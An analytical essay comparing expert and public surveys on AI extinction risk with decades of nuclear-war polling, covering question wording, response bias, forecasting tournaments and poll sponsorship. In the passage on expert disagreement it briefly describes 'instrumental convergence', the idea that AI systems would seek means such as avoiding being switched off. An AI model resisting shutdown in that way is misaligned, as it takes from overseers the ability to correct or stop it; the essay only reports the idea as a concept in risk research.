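Nobody seems to have repeated the 1990 survey with people who expect AI to cause human extinction. The closest evidence is about people who fear losing their jobs to AI. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* uses surveys of American workers from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers with this fear were about eight percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year. The analysis accounted for whether people's saving had already been falling, partly to allow for those who are always pessimistic about money.

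Economists would normally expect workers who fear losing their jobs to save more, because they have a reason to build up a reserve. The worried workers may have saved less because they were already short of money. Researchers who in future find less saving among people who fear extinction will have to check whether worry about wages explains it.

Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, explain that they have not been saving for their children's college education and are taking an expensive holiday instead, because they expect AI to transform the economy. Someone who knew only about their finances could easily have mistaken them for people who expected the end of the world.

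*You can't really bet on doom* recounts an opposite case that the psychologist Paul Bloom encountered. A computer science professor told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct within about ten years. When Bloom asked afterwards whether the professor was saving for retirement or the children's education, the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the forecast had no effect on how the professor lived.

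The essay defends people like the professor on several grounds. Someone who is right about the danger but wrong about the date can spend their savings and then need them. People who don't expect a normal future have no standard path to follow, and anyone who visibly abandons the usual one may lose the trust of colleagues and family. Losing that trust matters most to people trying to persuade others to take the risk seriously. The essay also notes that even people with a fatal illness change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. This is in some tension with the Huntington's findings, though a young person deciding about college has more plans left to change than someone with a year to live.

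Someone who bets on extinction cannot collect if they win, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, $100 in advance. If humanity still exists in 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. For a person who values a dollar now and a dollar in 2030 equally, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is worth taking only if they think extinction by then is more likely than not. An impatient person would take it even if they thought extinction much less likely, so accepting the bet is weak evidence of what someone believes.

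Some writers who take the risk seriously advise against drastic changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for people who think doom is probable and near. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* warns that an apocalyptic mood is bad for long-term planning and mental health. A reader of the essay on betting argued that someone who sees a 95% chance of disaster should plan their finances for the other 5%, because that is when they will need a pension.

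The strength of this defence depends on the probability a person gives. By the saving formula above, a worker who puts the chance of extinction before retirement at 20% should save about a ninth less than someone who sees no danger, a difference that would be hard to notice among expenses such as mortgages and school fees. At 95% the worker should save only a tenth of the usual amount, and at 99% hardly anything. Ordinary saving is therefore close to what one would expect from a person who sincerely says 20%, but it would be very hard to explain in a professor who says 99%.

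## What specialists said when they were surveyed

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the median answer to questions about extinction has been 5% or 10%. A forecast of 99% is far outside the usual range for people who work on AI. Newspapers reported the medians as the judgement of experts, which gives them more weight than a poll of the public. But many of the difficulties in interpreting the public's answers also apply to the researchers' answers. Nobody seems to have surveyed nuclear weapons specialists regularly in the 1980s.

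### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2022 it contacted about 4,270 researchers from two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. For 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 (15%) of the 18,459 people with working email addresses replied. AI Impacts offered them $50 each because a pilot had shown that payment brought in more replies.

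Each researcher got one of three extinction questions at random. In the basic version, they estimated how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third added a limit of 100 years. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, in which they had to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

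| Event | 2022: median (mean) | 2023: median (mean) | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 41–50% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 41–50% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, if such machines exist | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | 38% |

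The means for the three extinction questions are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. On the basic question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%. A newspaper could report either figure, but neither describes a consensus. On the broader question, one researcher in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, they gave the same chance for 2047. Their answers about extinction hardly changed, and the mean probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The advances of that year seem to have made researchers expect powerful AI sooner without changing how likely they thought it was to end in disaster.

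Other surveys have produced lower figures. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. People favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 2% to 5% when only a few more people give the higher answer.

### How wording affects researchers

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason. Yet the researchers who got the narrower question gave a higher mean answer, 19.4% compared with 16.2%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 661 people answered one version and 1,321 the other. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have raised their answers as a group, as it did those of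 YouGov's respondents in April 2023.

The 100-year limit made little difference to the answers. Researchers may have ignored it, as the public seems to ignore the time limit in questions about nuclear war. But someone who expects machines to outperform people by about 2047 may also expect most of the danger to come within a century, and could reasonably give almost the same answer with or without the limit.

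Wording had a far larger effect on forecasts of progress. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, including the questions about particular jobs asked before the one about occupations. They accept that such differences are evidence against treating any single figure as accurate.

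The extinction questions also cover "permanent and severe disempowerment", which people could survive, perhaps in a world that machines run without regard to human wishes. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and gives some evidence that the share is low. Headlines in January 2024 nevertheless announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised both the coverage and the survey. It reported that a former president of a leading AI association had read the questions and declined to answer because of how they approached the subject.

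Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean something much smaller, as the public's answers in odds might suggest. AI Impacts replies that anyone who had 0.0001% in mind would round it to 0% or 1%. Many researchers also answered 10% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant tiny numbers. This is a good argument against reading 5% as one in a million, but some people may still have used 5% as a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I can't exclude it", much as others use 50% to say they don't know.

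### Who replies

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and if worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because of the topic.

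Specialists in AI safety probably replied more often than others, but enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the result. Only about 10% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was still 5%.

Some groups replied at different rates. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they looked for participation bias across such groups. These checks are useful, but they can't show how people of the same sex and background differ in their willingness to answer.

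A fairly small difference of that kind would be enough to lower the median, which is the number in the headlines. On the question about five outcomes, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more. If 48% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the figure for all researchers would be just under half, and the median would fall below 5%, though probably not far, perhaps to 2% or 3%. Researchers as a whole could see almost no danger only if the difference between those who replied and those who didn't were huge.

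Specialists' careers could bias their answers in either direction. People who have spent years building AI have a reason to think it is safe, while people seeking money for safety research have a reason to think it isn't. Researchers may also enjoy believing that their field is powerful enough to end the world. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% in both industry and universities, so the result doesn't depend on one type of employer, but this doesn't rule out career bias because both groups work in AI.

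In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why estimates of existential risk range from Yann LeCun's effectively zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Experts' feelings about their field probably matter too, since a scientist who loves the subject may find it hard to imagine it killing anyone.

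This could mean that learning about the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry read more about them while those who find the subject far-fetched don't. Field's survey can't show which explanation is right. In the AI Impacts data, those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, so further thought at least doesn't seem to reassure people.

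### Specialists against forecasters

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting the future, so the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other threats with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. From June to October, 169 participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

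These were the median forecasts at the end. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe | 8% | 4% |

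After months of argument, the AI specialists still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Individual answers varied much more. Excluding the few participants who said exactly zero, one in twenty put the risk below one in a million, and one in twenty put it at 37% or higher.

The nuclear specialists, though there were only a dozen or so, also put the probability of nuclear extinction about seven times as high as the superforecasters did. So the gap can't be due only to something peculiar to AI or its researchers. People who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, and studying it all day may make it easy to imagine. But specialists may also know about risks that a generalist would miss.

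The Forecasting Research Institute then chose 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work through their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

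The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a broader range of harms. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe damage, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could cause harm and how extreme that harm could be.

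Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be scored. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI did so in the summer of 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The result favours the specialists, who had thought it nearly four times as likely, but it doesn't make them right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who predict well over five to eight years also take a different view of long-term risks. More questions fall due in 2030, including one on deaths from nuclear weapons.

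### The latest figures

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of its 2024 survey and describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Other researchers still use the 2023 survey as their benchmark for extinction risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the 2023 survey's basic question to 241 AI models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. The models' answers are hardly independent evidence, since the models were trained on what people have written about the subject.

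The most recent specialist probabilities come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned repeatedly since 2025. It includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. Experts gave one answer for a world in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another for a world in which it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans.

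| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimates in the two columns depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to progress, which most polls leave to the respondent. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total danger to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Two experts who agree on every number in the table could therefore give very different overall probabilities if one expects slow progress and the other rapid.

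The smallest event in that round was an AI-caused incident by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance and superforecasters 70%. The superforecasters, who had been far less worried than the experts about extinction in 2022, were slightly more pessimistic here. They don't seem to expect slower progress either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expects AI that can beat very good professionals at almost all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. The median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

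Expert survey results can also be misread because of how a question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the first results from its expert panel, included a question about the pace of AI progress. Panel members had predicted how the panel would later judge that pace, but the report treated their predictions as the probability of each outcome. The two can differ, since someone who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

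Individual warnings have been much higher than the panel's medians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Hubinger's figure was more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk is the same each year, Hubinger's minimum comes to about 1% a year and Williams's figure to 33%. Averaging these estimates would not make sense, because their time frames differ and Williams's is conditional. People who volunteer a number to the press are also likely to have strong views.

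Two other recent surveys measured opinions about policy more than probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of the 111 American national security specialists surveyed thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would accept to keep their country's lead in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, supported the project. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, but a gap of at least 15 points would be large for a change of wording alone.

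### Nuclear specialists in the 1980s

Physicists and defence officials argued constantly about nuclear war in the 1980s, but nobody seems to have surveyed them repeatedly about how likely it was. Pollsters could reach such people. In 1982 the Chicago Council interviewed several hundred leaders as well as the public, mainly about policy, and in 1986 a pollster asked physicists about Reagan's missile defence plan.

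The Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was the nearest thing to a regular expert judgement of nuclear risk. It shows how close the scientists who set it think the world is to catastrophe. They moved it to four minutes to midnight in 1981, three in 1984 and six in 1988. They made the 1984 move when the public's expectation of war was already falling from its peak. But a minute on the clock does not correspond to a fixed probability, and the scientists set it partly to alarm people into action.

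The other estimates of the risk of nuclear war come from individuals, and they vary as widely as those for AI. President Kennedy reportedly thought that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been "between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who had attended the same meetings and read the same intelligence, later put it as low as one in a hundred. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance that a crisis like Cuba would lead to a full nuclear war at between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or between 0.2% and about 5% over a decade.

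Nearly half of Americans called a nuclear war likely in 1982. What well-informed people thought at the time would be a better test of whether the public was too frightened than the fact that no war came. The public's alarm would look quite reasonable if specialists had typically put the chance at 30% within ten years, but it would look like panic if they had said 2%. Without a survey of specialists, nobody can use the nuclear polls to show that the public exaggerates catastrophic risks compared with experts, or apply that lesson to AI.

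### Later surveys of nuclear specialists

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create a programme to secure former Soviet weapons, asked 85 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world. Their average estimate was 16.4% within five years and 29.2% within ten. Most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry one out, so these are not estimates of the chance of war between superpowers.

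The specialists' average answers for five and ten years are consistent. If the chance is the same every year, 16.4% over five years implies 30.1% over ten, which is almost exactly what they said. The public's answers in separate polls rise much less as the period gets longer. But Lugar's specialists saw both periods in one questionnaire, which made it easy to be consistent, and the averages could match even if some individuals' answers didn't.

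Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. The average answer gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack in the ten years to 2015. None happened, but this is weak evidence that 29% was too high, because the same answer implied a 71% chance of no attack. Lugar had also chosen the respondents, many of whom worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and had the same kind of professional stake that critics see in AI safety researchers.

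The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study of nuclear risk came closer to the fears of the 1980s. The institute asked 110 specialists and 41 experienced generalist forecasters how likely it was that a nuclear disaster would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median specialist put the chance at 4.5%, again several times the median forecaster's 1%. Spread evenly over the period, those estimates are about 2.2% and 0.5% per decade.

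Neither study can substitute for a survey from 1982. By 2005 the Soviet Union had been gone for over a decade, and the specialists surveyed in 2024 were thinking about the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal. But both studies show that specialists also take the danger seriously in calmer times.

### Gaps between specialists and the public

The public seems to rate nuclear danger higher than specialists do. In 1983, people in Pittsburgh and Chicago gave average estimates equal to about 10% and 16% per decade, five to seven times the specialists' median of 2.2% in 2024. Part of that gap comes from the forty years between the surveys, and part from the 2024 question leaving out nuclear wars that kill fewer than ten million people. A few very high answers can also raise an average much more than a median. The true gap is therefore probably smaller, and might be small.

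The public is not clearly more pessimistic about AI than specialists are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the public gave a 35% chance of an AI incident that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. On extinction by 2100, the college graduates surveyed in 2022 gave a median of 2% when they answered in percentages, and the tournament's AI specialists gave 3%. If the graduates' answers in odds are closer to what they believe, they were vastly less worried than the specialists.

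Polls with verbal labels, by contrast, make the public look more alarmed than researchers. In June 2026, 27% of American voters called extinction from AI likely. If "likely" means more than an even chance, well under 10% of the researchers in the 2023 survey could have agreed, at least on the question about five outcomes, where only one in ten gave a probability of 25% or more. It may be that the typical member of the public is no more alarmed than the typical researcher, but that a larger share of the public is very alarmed. Many voters may also use "likely" for a chance that a researcher would put at 10%.

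The clearest gap between AI experts and the public is in their enthusiasm for the technology. In Pew's 2024 survey, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. NCSA's *Pew Research Center 2024 Artificial Intelligence Survey Published* (2025) reports that both groups nevertheless wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would be too weak. Optimism and fear of extinction can go together. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

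Extinction is also seldom researchers' first concern. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports more than 4,000 researchers' answers to an open question about what worried them most, and concludes that existential threats were not a prominent concern. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of those invited replied, compared with 15% in its own survey. The two results would be compatible even if both samples were perfect, because an open question measures salience. A person can believe there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about false information or job losses. Americans' answers about nuclear war in 1983 showed the same split between worry and priorities.

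In a 2023 survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right about how people picture the danger, but the typical researcher in the same survey put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at about 5%, so members of the public who worry about it can't all have misunderstood.

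## How the two threats differ in the minds of respondents

Polls from the 1980s and the 2020s differ in method and historical setting as well as in the threat they ask about. Pollsters can remove the first two differences by asking the same people about both threats in one poll. Several have done so since 2016, and nuclear war has ranked above AI each time, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the form of the question.

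### Both threats in one survey

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible cause of extinction, which placed it fifth of nine causes. More were concerned about nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

AI was fifth again in August 2025, when people could pick up to three likely causes from a list. In YouGov's *Survey* (2025), 55% picked nuclear war and 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence". In Britain, *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 adults to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause extinction within 100 years. It estimated that 42% of the population would name nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction and 9% would name AI.

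The table adds the survey of April 2023 in which Americans could choose only one cause.

| Form of the question | Nuclear | AI | People choosing AI for every 100 choosing nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about each cause (US, 2023) | 66% | 46% | 70 |
| Likelihood of each cause (US, 2023) | 70% | 44% | 63 |
| Pick up to three causes (US, 2025) | 55% | 16% | 29 |
| Write down three causes (Britain, 2024) | 42% | 9% | 21 |
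| Pick one cause (US, 2023) | 42% | 4% | 10 |

AI seems about two-thirds as alarming as nuclear weapons when people can express concern about every threat, but it falls far behind when they can pick only one or three. Most people who say they are concerned about extinction from AI would apparently name some other danger first.

Seeing AI on a list also makes people more likely to choose it. In a British poll from 2023, 17% picked AI from a list, nearly twice the 9% who named it unprompted a year later. Fewer people chose climate change with a list (38%) than without one (58%). Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of AI until they see it, and that others think of it but worry about looking silly.

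Limiting the number of choices can also distort comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, although the following spring Democrats were slightly more concerned than Republicans about AI ending humanity. In the August poll, 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI.

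YouGov has repeated the pick-three question in Britain for years, so answers about both threats can be compared over time. The table draws on three YouGov publications: an article from 2016, a report on the effect of the war in Ukraine, and a 2023 article on the growing number of Britons who see AI as a danger to humanity.

| Britain | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 5% |
| Early 2022 | 43% before the invasion of Ukraine, 61% after | 7% |
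| 2023 | 55% | 17% |

Concern about each threat grew after news about it. Russia's invasion raised the figure for nuclear war by 18 points and left the other causes almost unchanged. In the year of ChatGPT's rise and the 2023 extinction statement, AI was the only cause whose figure increased. Yet the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetimes stayed at about one in ten, so people had changed their minds about what might end humanity but not about how likely that was.

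### Nuclear war in the 2020s

In YouGov's poll of late 2025, 46% of Americans thought a nuclear war involving their country was likely within ten years and 37% thought it unlikely. In Gallup's poll of April 1982, the figures were 48% and 45%. Among those who gave an opinion, 55% of respondents in 2025 and 52% in 1982 thought such a war likely. The polling methods differ, so the small difference means little, but fear of nuclear war at the 1982 level is evidently not unique to the early 1980s.

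Between the early 1980s and 2025, Gallup recorded 28% in 1991 and 37% in 1998. Before the 2025 poll, the early 1980s looked like the exception. The 2025 result makes it equally plausible that the years after the Cold War were the exception. Four readings in 43 years are too few to show which level is normal.

In the 2025 poll, 52% of Americans said the chance of a nuclear war was greater than ten years earlier, and only 9% said it was smaller. TASS's *US, UK, French citizens see World War III coming* reports that, in Politico's polling, the share expecting a world war within five years rose from 38% in 2025 to 46% in February 2026. The belief that such a war would involve nuclear weapons has hardly changed since the 1940s. In February 2024, 68% told YouGov that a future world war would probably involve them, which is within the range of 63% to 79% that Fiske reported for the decades after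 1946.

The early 1980s may have been more unusual for the attention people paid to nuclear war than for how many expected one. In 1982 the expectation of war came with a mass movement for a nuclear freeze. Issues & Insights' *2/3 Of U.S. Voters ‘Concerned’ About Nuclear War* (2026) says that nuclear weapons now get little serious attention outside policy circles. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 65% of Americans were concerned about living through a nuclear war, but about half had never considered what they would do in a nuclear attack. Nearly half the public can therefore call a catastrophe likely without much political activity following, and the same may be true of the similar share that says it fears AI.

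The 2025 answers were also more partisan than Fiske's review would suggest. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought a nuclear war was likely. In the same poll, 88% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans lacked confidence in Donald Trump's ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons, so some Democrats who thought war was likely were probably expressing distrust of the president. Distrust of Trump can't explain the whole rise since the Cold War, because even the Republican figure was nine points above the national figure for 1991.

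Verasight got a lower result in October 2024, when 32% thought a nuclear war likely within three years, 50% thought it unlikely and 19% didn't know. The shorter horizon should lower the figure, but the question did not mention the United States, so a war between India and Pakistan would count, which should raise it. In the 1998 poll that Moore describes, more people expected a nuclear attack between other countries than a nuclear war involving their own.

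### What people know about each danger

Americans who answered nuclear polls in 1982 knew that two atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. AI has no equivalent of Hiroshima, and experts disagree about how it could cause extinction and about what they are predicting. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the field call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Some mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

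If specialists use one word for several events, members of the public who say they are "somewhat concerned" may be imagining an even wider range. Their answers are also harder to check for consistency than answers about nuclear war. Fiske could combine people's views on the chance of a nuclear war with their views on surviving it, but there is no agreed chain of events leading to extinction by AI that a pollster could split into separate questions.

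Hiroshima did not give most Americans a detailed picture of nuclear war. When Fiske and colleagues asked people to describe one, the replies contained about twice as much abstract content, such as "utter destruction", as concrete detail. People also talked more about ruined buildings than about human suffering, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about the suffering. Many Americans still do not know which countries have nuclear weapons. In July 2026, 77% identified their own country as having them, and 33% identified France (YouGov, 2026).

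Hiroshima is also weak evidence about whether a nuclear war could kill everybody. *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a guide to working on the issue, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.005–1%. Even if the chance of war is 20% and the existential risk is 1%, only one nuclear war in 20 would be an existential catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, describes deep uncertainty about the subject as a whole.

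In 2023, 70% of Americans told YouGov that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. They had good evidence that nuclear war would be terrible, but they may have had as little evidence that it would end the human race as they had that AI would. Their better evidence about nuclear war is therefore a serious problem for comparing AI extinction with nuclear war, as Gallup's and YouGov's best-known questions do, but a much smaller one for comparing it with nuclear extinction.

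### Governments and companies

A few governments control the world's nuclear weapons, while private companies build the most advanced AI. People who resent those companies can express their resentment by saying that AI will end humanity. This resentment is common enough to matter. In YouGov's *Survey* (2026), 74% of Americans were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies.

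Company control of AI could also lower the figures. No authority stood above Washington and Moscow in 1982, but governments can regulate companies, and a respondent who expects them to do so has less reason to worry. Likely voters at least want government involvement, preferring government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24% in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Answers about extinction may therefore depend partly on respondents' guesses about future laws, which few pollsters ask about.

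But people distrust governments too. AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas is low* (2026) reports that 92% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 20% of Republicans had little or no trust in the president to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons. A person who distrusts the president and a person who distrusts the head of an AI company can both give an alarmed answer for much the same reason, which is that they themselves have little power over the danger. In the 1980s Americans could vote out their own president but not the Soviet leadership, and today they can vote for regulation but can't dismiss a company's board. Who controls the technology probably affects what people want done more than how much danger they report.

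### A danger people use at work

In 1982, few Americans had direct experience of nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2026, 18% of Americans told YouGov that they used AI tools at least daily, and 26% said they never used them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a probability-based panel, found that 34% had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Many people also expect benefits from AI. In an earlier survey by the centre that year, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one.

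People who use a technology every day may draw on that experience when asked about extinction. Someone whose chatbot gets simple facts wrong may find the idea of it destroying humanity absurd, and someone who relies on it may not want to think of it as dangerous. In Britain in 2023, YouGov found that 17% of people's first thoughts about AI concerned an apocalypse, while 52% concerned everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society.

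People who use AI have a better opinion of it in general than people who don't. In the summer of 2026, 29% of the heaviest users and 54% of non-users told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike it are also less likely to use it.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reduce the fear that it will cause extinction. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs. Frequent users had also been more concerned than non-users in April 2023. At least some of that gap is probably real, because 70% of frequent users and 69% of non-users were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. If careless answers alone explained the gap on AI, frequent users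 should have looked more worried about nuclear weapons too.

People saw benefits in nuclear weapons too. In 1945, 69% of Americans thought the development of the atomic bomb was a good thing. Moore suggests this was largely because they credited it with ending the war against Japan. Eighty years later, 33% told YouGov that their country's nuclear weapons made them feel safer, and 26% said less safe.

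### When the technology changes and the question doesn't

YouGov first asked whether AI would end the human race when ChatGPT was about four months old. Three years later, a third of Americans thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and one in ten thought it was more intelligent than people. The question's wording had hardly changed, but respondents may have had a very different technology in mind. The results were 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2026, which could be because more capable systems made people more afraid while familiarity made them less so.

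Changes in AI could make long-run trends in AI polls almost meaningless. But nuclear weapons also changed enormously, from bombs carried by aircraft to thousands of warheads on missiles, yet Fiske found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed "remarkably little" over four decades. The main exception was beliefs about survival. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military could provide complete protection or at least prevent heavy damage, and by the 1980s most people had given up that hope. The public seems to have noticed that the weapons had become more destructive, without steadily raising its estimate of the chance of war.

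Americans also expect AI to change surprisingly little. YouGov asked in 2026 how AI compared with professionals now and how it would compare in ten years:

| Share who think AI is better than professionals | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |

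People who expect so little progress in a decade are unlikely to revise their views on extinction each time a company releases a new model. Their idea of AI probably changes much more slowly than AI does. Pollsters could test this by repeating the extinction question over time and asking respondents each time to describe the AI they have in mind.

### Who pays for the polls

Some AI polls come from organisations that want to influence policy, such as the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute. A sponsor can affect the result by choosing which alternatives people see. In the AI Policy Institute survey of June 2026, 57% of likely voters supported a ban on local data centres when the alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules. Support fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. The institute published both results, but another sponsor could have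 published only the one that suited its campaign.

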